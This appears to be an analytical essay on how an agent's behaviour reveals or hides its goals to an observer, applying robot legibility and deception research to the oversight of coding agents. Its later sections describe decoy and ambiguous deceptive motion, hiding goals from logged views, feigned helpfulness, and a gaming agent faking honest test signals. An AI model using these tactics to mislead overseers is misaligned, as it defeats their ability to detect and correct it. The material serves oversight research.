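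They tested seven values of the cap on videos of a dot moving toward one of two goals. The lowest, which they label β = 0, is the minimum possible cost and allows only the straight path. The others were 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each participant watched one 28-second video and stopped it when confident of the goal, and 297 responses were usable. Every path with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one. Legibility was highest at β = 40. The researchers had predicted that it would fall significantly at higher values, but it did not.

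The individual responses suggested why. With the widest detours, people tended either to guess right away or to wait until the end, so the measure captured little of how they interpreted the middle of the path. The researchers therefore showed 90 new participants the first half of a path and asked for a guess. People were less confident at β = 320 than at β = 40, with confidence in a wrong answer counted against them. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for this comparison, but its t value of 2.43 corresponds to about 0.02.) They also believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001), a possibility that the observer model leaves out.

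The experiment gives solid evidence that the score kept predicting gains that people did not show, and that the largest detours made people doubt that the list of goals was complete. But the evidence for a general limit is thin, because the experiment used a single scene with a dot, and the value of 40 has no meaning outside that scene. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the limit keeps the robot away from places where the observer model fails but does not correct the model.

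Later planners have the same problem. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes that a planner can raise legibility indefinitely by accepting less efficient plans, so someone almost always has to balance legibility against efficiency. Robots can now learn legible movements from data, but *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) points out that one prominent system that does this still relies on hand-tuned weights.

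### Working beside the robot

Guessing a robot's goal from a video is easier than guessing it while doing a job. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of several colored cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional," which avoids collisions but may take a strange route. The researchers generated the functional paths with a planner that searches at random and deliberately picked the least legible from a small set, so the comparison between legible and predictable motion is more informative than comparisons with functional motion.

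When the cups stood close together, participants identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. As the theory predicts, there was no difference when the cups stood far apart. Twelve participants preferred the legible motion overall. But legible motion did not significantly reduce the time to complete the whole order (p = 0.27). Some people who had guessed correctly hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure, which used up part of the time they had saved. Overseers who get an early clue to an agent's goal may well pause to check it too, and perhaps they would be right to.

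Participants rated the robot's ability to reason about how to help them almost the same whether it moved legibly or predictably. Like the learners in Ho and colleagues' grid games, they benefited from the clearer motion without giving the robot much credit for trying to help. They also rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the straight one, and some described it as the natural or direct way to reach. But when 16 other people only had to say which video better matched their expectations, about 70% chose the straight path. The researchers conclude that people who need to infer a goal come to believe they expected whichever motion made the goal easy to infer. Asking overseers whether an agent behaved as they expected could therefore be a poor test of whether it did.

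The functional motion produced a different mistake. Some participants thought the robot was searching for a cup, and one said that it "tricked me," although the odd path was only a product of random search. (Motion that a robot plans in order to mislead is a separate problem, which comes up later with other false signals.)

A robot can also move legibly to show what it has inferred about the person. In shared control, a user steers a robot arm while the robot tries to infer her goal and helps her reach it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that exaggerates its movement toward the inferred goal. Users could see when the inference was correct and hand over control earlier, which reduced their effort by 27% in a physical study and by 47% in simulation. This is closer to oversight than the tea orders are, because the user decides whether to let the robot carry on.

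### What the observer can see

The original score assumes that the observer sees the hand's exact position at every moment. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) drops this assumption. Someone sitting beside the robot can hardly see its hand swing to the side, because the hand is moving toward or away from her. The planner therefore projects the path onto the flat image she sees, then calculates the cost and the goal probabilities there. The farther bottle appears higher in that image, so a robot reaching for it swings its hand upward. To someone with a complete view, this path is less legible than the usual one.

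They treated obstructions in a similar way. The hand's path has no effect on the observer while it is hidden, so the planner exaggerates the motion only where she can see it and moves the hand straight elsewhere. In an online test with a small window in the obstruction, the planner routed the dot past the window, and people's guesses improved.

In another online study, with a simulated robot arm, people guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the planner took their viewpoint into account and 20% of the time when it did not. The improvement is large, but both rates are below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two bottles, the number shown in the paper's illustrations. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that changing the arm's motion may not be enough for some viewpoints. In a related test with a dot, people became less sure of the goal when the dot came down toward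 it at the end, because the dot seemed to be changing its goal.

*Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, 2022) studied people who look in different directions. In its online study, 300 participants watched a robot waiter from five seats at a restaurant table and continuously reported whether they thought it was coming to them or to another table. The planner weighted each point on the path by how close it was to the center of the diner's field of view, and it no longer favored early movements that the diner might not see. From the most restricted seat, the ordinary legible path was in view for 25% of the trip, compared with about 44% for the path planned for that seat.

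This helped people in seats with a restricted view, who were sure of the right table for longer. It did not help those who could already see everything, and in at least one such seat the goal became less clear. Paths planned for one seat also tended to be less clear from the others. When several people supervise the same agent, a display that suits one may confuse the rest. A planner can also exploit such differences. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses Dragan's observer model to plan motion that is either legible or illegible to several observers.

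Even where the new paths helped, they could cause more moments of confusion. At one seat, viewers who had made up their minds became unsure again 0.81 times per trip on average, against 0.38 with the ordinary path. These moments clustered after a sharp turn. The observer model always gave the right table a higher probability of being the robot's goal, because the robot was closer to it. But many viewers said they had judged by the robot's direction of movement or by where it seemed to be looking, and after the turn it seemed about to pass them by. Taylor and colleagues had corrected the model's assumption about what people can see, but not its assumption about what they pay attention to.

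A robot's gaze seems to help people predict its goal. Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, asked 28 people to predict where a humanoid robot would touch a screen. The robot turned its head toward the target, moved its arm part of the way, or did both. People were most accurate with both cues and responded fastest with gaze alone. Their average error fell from 121 mm when the arm stopped at 60% of its path to 85 mm when it stopped at 80%. However, everyone saw the shorter movements first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

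### When the observer model is wrong

A legibility score measures how well a path conveys the robot's goal to the modeled observer. People can understand less than the score suggests, and the same exaggeration that helped in one experiment can hurt in another. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) first filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles. When asked to make their choice clear to someone across the table, the participants moved more slowly, opened their hand earlier in the movement, and sometimes changed their grip. Few visibly exaggerated the path.

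The researchers then built every combination of these cues into a simulated arm, and 30 people watched videos of it and guessed the target. The score was the fraction of the video that had passed when they guessed correctly, or 1 if they were wrong, so lower is better.

| Cues in the robot's motion | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.629 |
| Slower motion and changed grip | 0.460 |
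| Exaggerated path and changed grip | 0.493 |
| All four cues | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made people's guesses worse, yet the combination of all four cues did best. Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the guesses got worse because people saw the motion from a single flat viewpoint and could not judge depth well. That fits what Nikolaidis and colleagues found, but it is a guess made after the fact. The measure also favors slow motion somewhat, because the same thinking time takes up a smaller fraction of a longer video. Exaggeration clearly worked with the dot and the tea cups, so this result doesn't show that it fails in general, but a designer can't assume it will work in a new setting.

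The number of objects also matters. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2025) had 40 people watch real robots reach for one of five objects in a neat row or one of 20 scattered over a table. They compared a planner that had done best in an earlier survey with a new one, in which imaginary forces pull the hand toward its target and push it away from everything else. The two did about equally well with the neat row. In the clutter, people's guesses were much further off with both planners, but the new one had a clear advantage. A coding agent's possible aims are probably more like the cluttered table than the neat row.

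A robot can also be clear about something the observer doesn't need to know. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a narrow hallway while a robot came toward them. In one condition, the robot moved to make its destination clear. In a hallway that means going straight ahead, so legible and predictable motion are the same. But people already know that the robot is going to the other end, and they need to know which side it will pass on. In other conditions the robot signaled its passing side, and in two of these it adapted its choice of side to what the person seemed to be doing.

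On a nine-point scale, people rated the robot's competence at 4.62 when it signaled its destination, 5.05 when it made no attempt to be legible, and 5.66 and 5.75 with the two adaptive methods. The difference between the first two ratings was not significant. People also changed speed more abruptly when the robot signaled its destination than when it signaled a side. Some of the benefit must have come from the robot getting out of the way, since people rated it no more competent when it signaled a randomly chosen side than when it made no attempt to be legible. People's answers about whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between methods. In a second study, with another 45 participants, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

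The overseer of the coding agent is in a similar position to the people in the hallway. She already knows that the agent is supposed to get the test to pass, so she learns nothing new from seeing it make progress toward that. She wants to know whether it will repair the bug or game the test, and the agent's observer model has to include that distinction before the agent can reveal it. Even if the agent scored well against such a model, researchers would still need to check the result with real overseers. They could use the method from the follow-up with 90 people, which would mean stopping the overseers partway through, asking what they think the agent is doing, and letting them answer that it is none of the listed options.

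## What if the observer has never considered the agent's real goal?

The people watching the robot arm knew which bottles it might be reaching for. An overseer has no such list of possible goals for a coding agent, which makes a long series of separate choices about what to open, change and run. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, have studied observers whose list of goals is incomplete. They found that a plan can make the true goal obvious to a modeled observer and still convince people that the agent has a different goal.

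### Coffee or mail

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that runs errands in an office. It moves only down, left or right on a grid and never enters the same square twice. The floor manager watches to make sure it is working properly. She thinks it is fetching either coffee or mail, though she knows there may be errands she hasn't thought of. The robot is fetching coffee.

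Planning researchers judge the robot's route by three properties. Legibility means the same as it did for the arm. Predictability in this field usually means how well someone who has seen the start of the route can anticipate the rest. *Explicability* is how well the behavior fits at least one explanation the observer already considers possible, whether or not that explanation is true.

If the robot starts along a short route that leads equally well to the coffee and the mail, its behavior is explicable but not legible. If it takes a short route that leads only to the coffee, its behavior is both. If it wanders in a way that makes no sense for either errand but leaves only one way to finish, the manager can predict every remaining step without knowing why the robot went that way.

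Explicability depends on what the observer knows. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that avoids the straight path to its goal because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall. The route is sensible, but it looks wrong to anyone who doesn't know about the arm. The paper adds that expectations are harder to model for tasks than for motion. A designer can reasonably assume that people expect a moving robot to take a short path, but people may have vastly different ideas about how an agent should carry out a task. They surely differ this way about programming tasks.

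Suppose the office robot goes so far to one side that it can no longer get back to the mail. A real floor manager would probably wonder what had gone wrong. But by the definition of legibility used for the arm, this plan is highly legible, because an observer who believes the robot wants either coffee or mail must conclude that it wants coffee.

### Making room for the unexpected

Sreedharan and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in the earlier work on legibility that the observer is certain the true goal is on her list. In their framework, she holds several models of the agent, each with its own goal, and one extra model, M₀, that stands for "something I have not thought of." M₀ gives every possible behavior the same small probability, as if the agent moved at random. The observer initially considers M₀ less likely than any model on her list. After seeing the start of a route,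 τ, she uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model M to P(M | τ).

The three properties then become quantities that she could calculate or the agent could estimate. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, define them as follows:

Explicability(τ) ∝ the sum of P(M | τ) over every model except M₀

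Legibility(τ) ∝ the sum of P(M | τ) over every model except M₀ that has the agent's true goal

Predictability(τ) ∝ P(the steps the agent will actually take next | τ)

The sum for legibility contains only some of the terms in the sum for explicability, so a route's legibility cannot exceed its explicability.

To illustrate the effect on the detour with invented numbers, suppose there are 25 ways to make the first five moves, so M₀ gives each a probability of 0.04. A robot fetching coffee takes the shared route with probability 0.45, the direct route to the coffee with probability 0.45, and the detour with probability 0.0001. A robot fetching mail takes these same routes with probabilities 0.45, 0.01 and 0. The observer gives M₀ a prior of 0.01 and divides the rest equally between coffee and mail.

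| First five moves | Belief in coffee without the catch-all | Belief in coffee with it | Belief in coffee or mail with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared route | 0.50 | 0.50 | over 0.99 |
| Direct route to the coffee | 0.98 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| Detour | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Without the catch-all, the detour is the robot's best signal that it is fetching coffee, because a robot fetching coffee would almost never go that way but one fetching mail never would. With the catch-all, the observer can also attribute the detour to "something else," which explains it far better than coffee does. The catch-all barely weakens the ordinary routes as signals.

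In this example, the observer considers the catch-all more likely than coffee once a coffee-fetching robot would make the observed moves on fewer than about one in 1,200 trips. If she gave the catch-all a prior of 0.1, the threshold would be about one in 110. The trust region in Dragan and Srinivasa's work also rules out extreme detours, but there the designer caps the path's cost function. Here the limit depends on how much the observer doubts that her list of goals is complete, which the designer has to estimate.

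### How people interpreted the detour

Sreedharan and colleagues tested this online with a similar office map. Each participant saw the start of one of two routes and guessed the robot's goal. Participants had read that coffee and mail were possible goals, but that the robot might have other tasks. The map also showed a plant and a trash bin, which the instructions left out. One route was a detour from which the robot could no longer reach the mail, and the other was an ordinary path to the coffee.

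Of the 30 people in the analysis who saw the detour, 27 said the robot wanted neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw the ordinary path, 28 correctly said it wanted coffee. These samples are small. The researchers collected 34 responses for each route, then dropped people who failed a question about the rules and two responses that seemed to come from the same person. This filtering can't explain the result, because even if everyone dropped from the detour group had answered "coffee," 27 of 34 would still have rejected both goals.

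It is less clear why people rejected them. An unrelated object stood in the direction of each route, so some participants may have thought the robot was going to the plant or the trash bin. That would be a specific new explanation, whereas M₀ treats the robot as random. The study also had no version without the hint and the extra objects, so it can't separate their effect from the detour's. But Dragan and Srinivasa's participants also became more likely to think a dot was heading for neither goal when its path swung very wide, so the detour itself probably matters.

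Two further studies in the same paper tested other predictions of the framework. In the first, people were slightly more surprised by a roundabout route when the map allowed more routes close to the one they expected (8.2 against 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, p = 0.04). This analysis included only the 22 of 34 people who had expected the robot to go straight. The result fits the idea that observers judge an act against its alternatives, as listeners do with a remark. In the second, people were about equally surprised by a route that fitted both errands and one that fitted only the coffee errand (p = 0.4), although a study with 63 people could easily have missed a modest difference.

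An observer who knows that the robot is trying to be understood may be more forgiving. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that she might interpret the robot's detour as an attempt to communicate, as pragmatic observers do. She would then have to reason about what the robot believes about her, and she could still suspect that it had broken down.

### Building legibility into planning and learning

An agent needs to weigh being understood against getting its work done. Researchers often describe the work as a Markov decision problem, which specifies the states of the world, the actions, the probability of each outcome, and the reward for each step. Q(x, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state x and then acts as well as possible. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns these values by trial and error.

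*Guess what I'm doing* (2022) introduced the *policy-legible* version of this problem, in which the agent earns a reward for actions that reveal its goal. With every goal equally likely beforehand, the reward, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) write it out in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, is

r(x, a) = exp(β · Q_true(x, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q_g(x, a))

The sum runs over all the goals g on the list, and β controls how strongly the observer expects good actions. This is inverse planning for a single step. Because the observer in the formula has no memory of earlier steps, the calculation takes only slightly more computation than an ordinary decision problem. However, Liu and colleagues point out that the agent must first know the best way to pursue its goal, which is hard when it works with others that are still learning.

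*Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions* (Faria, 2023) gives the example of a warehouse robot sent to fetch one item from a list. The most efficient route may take it past other items on the list, and a human partner will wonder why it didn't pick them up. Faria found that people inferred a robot's intentions better when it used the policy-legible method.

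The formula has no catch-all for other goals, so it compares the listed goals only with each other. Suppose β = 1 and there are two possible goals. An action worth 10 toward each goal earns a legibility reward of 0.5. A much worse action, worth 2 toward the true goal and −3 toward the other, earns 0.99. Like the office detour, the second action looks informative because it would make even less sense for the other goal.

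*The Mirror Agent Model*, which also covers the choice of what to announce, keeps the ordinary reward and adds a term for legibility. It takes the observer to be a copy of the agent and adjusts the value of each action:

Q_legible(x, a) = Q(x, a) + α · log P(true policy | x, a)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and α sets how much legibility counts. This part of the model draws on an experiment in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022). A simulated agent traveled through tunnels that contained obstacles and patches of four colors. It earned a point for each cell of its target color and lost ten points if it hit an obstacle, which also ended the run. The observer had to infer the target color.

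| Weight on legibility (α) | Observer's average belief in the true policy | Share of available reward collected | Tunnels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

With four colors, an observer who guessed at random would average 0.25, so the ordinary agent revealed very little. Most of the improvement came by α = 1. Raising α from 1 to 5 added only 0.03 to the observer's belief but increased the failure rate from 5% to 13%. In some layouts with a high α, the agent avoided other colors so thoroughly that it never crossed its own, even though nothing blocked it. Persiani and Hellström describe the losses as noticeable only at high settings, but even α = 0.1 raised failures from 1% to 5%, which would matter for an agent whose mistakes are serious. They did not test the behavior on people. Their simulated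 observer used the same values as the agent, so a human observer would probably have learned less.

The extra length needed to make a plan legible also varies from task to task. For *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, which first appeared at a workshop in 2021, Persiani and Hellström used existing planning software to generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal. Their program scored each plan by its legibility, averaged over its steps, minus a penalty for its length. With no penalty, the best plans in a delivery task were 3.1 times as legible as the shortest plans, but also 3.2 times as long. In a block-stacking task, they were 2.4 times as legible and 6.2 times as long. In a grid task, a gain of just 3% in legibility took 35% more steps. With a small penalty, the best delivery plans were 1.43 times as legible as the shortest plans and only 1.17 times as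 long. A penalty ten times larger removed nearly all of the gain in legibility in every task.

Some of the longest plans contained loops, which raised the score but hindered the task. This study had no human observers either, so we don't know whether the loops would have helped them. The people who demonstrated safe colors in Ho and colleagues' game also went back and forth, and they taught their observers something. But an overseer who saw a coding agent run the same command ten times would more likely conclude that it was stuck.

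These methods can also allow for observers who know or see less than the agent. In one of Persiani and Hellström's examples, a rescue robot can detect obstacles that are missing from its commander's map. It plans a route that looks clear on her map, even though it has to cross some of the obstacles. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) deals with an observer who sees only part of the agent's behavior, much like an overseer who reads only samples of an agent's log. In one of its grid problems, the agent's best policy changed with how likely the observer was to see its actions.

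### When the observer is a teammate

Acting legibly can save effort overall when the observer is working on the same task. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that have to meet at one of several exits. Only the leader knows which exit is right. If it takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell two of the exits apart for the first five steps and falls behind, and the two agents need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut, and they need 16.

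*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) simulated such teams on two tasks. In the first, a leader and a follower had to collect six food items in an order that only the leader knew, and both had to be present to pick up each item. The paper compared a leader that acted efficiently with one that used the policy-legible method, running each 250 times on seven grid sizes. Teams with the legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the seven. On the three largest grids, their followers recognized the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner.

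In the second task, two hunters had to surround seven fleeing prey one after another. On a 10 × 10 grid, teams with the legible leader needed about 90 steps, compared with 113 for the others. On the two larger grids, finishing times did not differ, even though the follower identified the next target sooner on the 15 × 15 grid. Similarly, people filling tea orders recognized the robot's cup earlier but did not complete the order significantly faster. Faria and colleagues suspect that a leader that goes straight for the prey gives them less chance to bunch together, which makes up for its target being harder to predict.

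A robot may also have several human watchers. In a thesis, Faria proposes averaging the legibility score over their viewpoints and compares this with planning for one viewer at a time. In an online study with 315 people, 79.6% of the correct answers came within the first six seconds of the movement when the robot had planned for the whole group, compared with 68.5% when it had planned for one person.

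The software follower's list of possible goals always included the true one. The follower also shared the leader's task, so an early clue could save the team some steps. An overseer benefits from an early clue only if it helps her decide whether to approve, correct or stop the agent, and her list may not include the goals that should worry her most.

### Goals missing from the overseer's list

The overseer in the earlier example thinks that her coding agent is either repairing the bug or gaming the test, and gives the two goals even odds. Suppose the agent opens a file of login credentials unrelated to the task, which an agent with either goal would do with probability 0.001. If she considers only these two goals, Bayes' rule leaves her at even odds even after this step, the most alarming in the run, because it is equally unlikely under both.

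If she also has a catch-all with a prior of 0.01, under which such a step has a probability of 0.04, the step raises her belief that the agent is doing something she hasn't thought of to 0.29. A second, equally strange step raises it to 0.94. She still doesn't know what the agent wants, but she has a reason to stop it and find out. Sreedharan and colleagues note that an observer who works with an agent for a long time may need a way to identify the new explanation, which their framework does not provide. They also cite a hypothesis that people are less surprised when an agent repeats the same kind of odd behavior. An overseer who got used to it in this way could stop noticing the steps she should investigate.

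An agent whose real goal is missing from the overseer's list can't score well on legibility whatever it does, because the score measures only her belief in models that share its goal. To reveal that goal, the agent would have to tell her directly or do something she can't explain. Its behavior can still be fully explicable, since it may repair the bug just as she expects while also pursuing another aim. Explicable behavior can therefore reinforce a false belief. The catch-all reacts only to behavior that looks wrong for every goal on the list. Training agents never to surprise their overseers would therefore remove one of the few signs of an unlisted goal, and the agent might still have that goal.

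## When can an overseer believe what an agent's behavior signals?

Most of the agents described so far use a model of the observer to help her draw correct conclusions, but an agent can use the same model to mislead her.

### Using the observer model to mislead

A legible robot arm takes the path that maximizes the observer's belief in its true goal. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, keep the same formula for her beliefs but make the robot minimize that belief over the whole movement:

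minimize ∫ P(G* | ξ up to time t) dt

With only two bottles, this is the same as maximizing the observer's belief in the wrong one. In the earlier example, the bottles stood two units apart and the robot was reaching for the right-hand one. If its hand swings two units to the left on the way, the modeled observer is 95% sure halfway through that it is reaching for the left-hand bottle. Making her 95% sure of the truth took a swing of only one unit and less than half the energy (5.2 against 13.2), because the hand was already drifting toward the correct bottle. Dragan and colleagues observe that with two goals, the easier it is to be legible, the more extra energy deception takes.

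In a study of how people would mislead an observer, six novices and a professional animator drew deceptive paths for a moving dot. In about two-thirds of cases, the novices used a decoy, exaggerating the movement toward the wrong goal before turning to the right one. In 14% they alternated between suggesting one goal and the other, and in 5% they kept the path ambiguous for as long as possible. A robot can produce all three kinds of motion with the same observer model. It can maximize the observer's belief in the decoy, alternate between raising belief in each goal, or keep the two beliefs as nearly equal as it can.

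The researchers then tested the decoy strategy on 234 people online. Each person watched part of one video and guessed the goal. The robot's own decoy path, a novice's and the animator's all fooled more people than a straight path did. The robot's path revealed the goal earliest, because the optimizer produces smooth curves, so the dot had to start turning early. By the last stopping point, 65% of viewers guessed the right goal. The novice's path hovered around the decoy first, which worked surprisingly well even near the end.

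Another 313 people each saw one of the three kinds of motion. As the model predicts, the decoy path misled people most, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching path. But many who watched the ambiguous path were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one goal, although it was moving straight up the middle. So an agent can leave an observer with a firm false belief by only withholding information.

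The strategy also worked with videos of a real robot arm, shown to 120 people. Some viewers explained away the evidence when the arm finally turned toward its real target. One thought it had jerked to one side to adjust for moving to the other side.

Later planners can deceive in more complicated settings. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) treats the task as a Markov decision problem and uses linear programming to find the best deceptive policy. In a grid with obstacles, the resulting paths led participants to guess wrong ten times as often as the shortest path did, and twice as often as paths from Dragan and colleagues' method, which improves a path only by small adjustments. The paper reports 320 participants, though its printed statistics fit a design with 240.

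Their observer model has a setting for how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. If she expects near-perfect efficiency, a small departure from the shortest paths is enough to mislead her. If she expects less, the agent has to go closer to the decoy. If she expects it to move almost at random, its movements can neither mislead nor inform her. In a simulation on Manhattan's road network, the agent had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. It took the shortest route when it had 30 minutes and made a detour toward the decoy when it had 40. A tight budget might limit a coding agent's ability to deceive in the same way, but it would also leave an honest agent less room to make its goal clear.

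An agent can also be honest with some observers and deceive others. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* assigns each observer a visible region and a motive from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). It rewards paths that reveal the goal to friendly observers and hide it from hostile ones, and where their views overlap, it favors the observer with the stronger motive. It can hide the goal by heading for a decoy or by staying out of the hostile observer's sight. In a simulation with four observers and three goals, only staying out of sight hid the goal from the hostile observers while giving the friendly ones any information. The friendly observers still gave the true goal an average probability of only about 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a blind guess. The demonstration is weak, and it had no human observers, but an agent that knows which of its actions its overseer logs could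 hide its goal in the same two ways.

A deceptive agent can also seem helpful at first and hostile only later. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* uses an observer model to generate short animations, including one with a plot twist. For that one, the program searches for a sequence in which a robot seems helpful in the first half and hostile in the second. The robot pushes another character toward the tile that character wants to reach, then keeps pushing until the character is trapped against a wall. An overseer who approved the robot's work halfway through would have had good evidence that it was helping.

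### What people learn from being deceived

People deceived by a robot may not realize that it was intentional, which could make it harder for them to recognize deception the next time. Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab the bottle that a robot was reaching for. After two practice rounds in which the robot moved predictably, it used a decoy path. Only seven participants thought it had deceived them intentionally. Two thought a programmer had made the motion by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way, perhaps because it needed to stretch.

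Across all 12 participants, ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell and ratings of its skill as an opponent rose. One person who saw the deception as intentional trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Others said they trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them. The sample is too small to show whether trust depends on recognizing that the deception was intentional, but people can mistake a deliberate deception for something the robot mechanically had to do. With a coding agent, an overseer has even more innocent explanations to choose from, such as a misread instruction or a poor search.

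In a second study, 51 participants could learn over six rounds. In each round, they guessed a dot's goal halfway through its path, then watched the rest. In the first round, the decoy path fooled everyone, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the last round, the decoy path was significantly less effective than the ambiguous one, because people can infer the right goal from a path that always suggests the wrong one of two.

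The researchers also tried a mixed strategy, treating the rounds as a game in which the robot wins whenever the person is wrong. The robot's best policy in that game is to lie at random half the time, which leaves the person no better off than guessing. In the experiment, this strategy caused more wrong answers overall than either of the others, though it had an advantage because the dot happened to be false in four of the six rounds. People were still following the dot's false signals in the sixth round. The result weakens the earlier advice to give an agent's signals extra weight if they had proved honest on previous tasks. A good record helps only if the agent has no reason to save its lies for important tasks.

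Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that can calculate how deceptive a path is can also detect when it is about to deceive someone by accident. Some people who worked with the tea-making robot felt tricked by an odd path that came from a random search. The robot could have chosen another path if it had checked this one against an observer model before moving. Similarly, a repairing agent could detect that editing only the source code would lower a literal observer's belief in repair to 0.44.

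### White lies

An agent can strengthen an observer's false belief about its goal just by behaving as she expects, if its real goal isn't among those she considers possible. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that this could be called a white lie if the agent can't tell her its goal and is only trying to keep the interaction smooth. They add that the observer can't tell whether such behavior is leading her to a true conclusion or a false one.

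Suppose an overseer believes that a good coding agent always reads the documentation before it edits a file. The agent already knows what the documentation contains, but opens it anyway so that she won't worry. This may spare her a pointless investigation, but it also gives her a less accurate idea of how the agent works, and she might rely on that idea when the documentation is out of date.

For such cases, Sreedharan and colleagues propose restricting the agent to plans that are optimal under its own model of the task. The agent would then choose the one that best fits the observer's expectations. They describe this as lying only by omission. The coding agent could open the documentation only if doing so made its plan no worse.

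This would rule out any pretense that makes a plan worse for the agent, but not other pretenses. If a gaming agent's plan is equally good with or without a second test, the restriction lets it add the test to look honest. An agent whose real goal includes being believed would satisfy the restriction even with a deception that takes a lot of effort, since that would be its optimal plan. The restriction therefore suits an agent with good aims that the overseer doesn't fully understand, but offers little protection against one with bad aims.

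### A gaming agent that wants to look honest

So far, the gaming agent in the coding example has been candid about its aim, adding a second test with probability 0.04 against the repairing agent's 0.90. Suppose that it now wants to look like a repairing agent. It has the same problem to solve as the repairing agent, namely how to raise a literal observer's belief in repair, and it reaches the same solution. Both add the test with probability 0.90, and an overseer who knows this should conclude

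P(repair | test added) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.90) = 0.50

The overseer is back at the even odds she started with. If she still assumes that gaming agents are candid, she will assign repair a probability of 0.96 and be wrong half the time.

Even a few pretenders weaken the signal. If one gaming agent in ten pretends and the rest are candid, the probability of repair given an added test is 0.88. If three in ten pretend, it falls to 0.75, the same as when no agent considers its audience. An overseer who sees an added test then gains nothing from the agents' efforts to be understood.

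Now suppose the overseer ignores the agent's test and runs one of her own, which the agent could not have predicted. It passes every real repair and one fake in ten. After a pass,

P(repair | pass) = 1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91

The table compares these approaches when every gaming agent pretends. As before, a lower score means more accurate beliefs.

| What the overseer relies on | Belief in repair after a good sign | Average score |
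|---|---|---|
| Agent's added test, assuming candor | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Agent's added test, read literally | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Agent's added test, allowing for pretenders | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Her own test | 0.91 | 0.05 |

The most confident reading of an agent's signal is the least accurate. An overseer who allows for agents faking the signal avoids error, but only because she ends up ignoring it. She learns more from running her own test, because an agent that is faking usually fails it.

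A signal can inform the overseer about an agent's goal only if agents that have that goal send it more often than agents that only want to appear to have it. This can happen when the agent's interests partly overlap with the overseer's, when faking the signal would leave a pretender worse off, or when the overseer can check the claim herself. Economists have studied all three cases.

### Signals that cost nothing

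Economists call a signal *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. A coding agent's statement that it has fixed the bug is cheap talk if nobody checks it. In the example, an added test is also cheap talk about the agent's purpose. The overseer can see that the test exists and that the code passes it, but an agent that picks its own test can pick one that a fake fix will pass.

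Cheap talk can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who has to act on what the sender tells her. Their interests partly differ. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the true value.

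Suppose an agent knows what share of a long job it has done correctly, and that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The overseer wants an accurate estimate. The agent wants her estimate to be 0.1 too high, and prefers estimates closer to that target. If she believed exact figures, it would overstate each one by 0.1. But she can believe a cruder report, in which the agent says only "low" when the share is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. She then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. An agent at exactly 0.3 wants her to estimate 0.4, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the reports. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "low," and above 0.3 it prefers "high," so it has no reason to lie.

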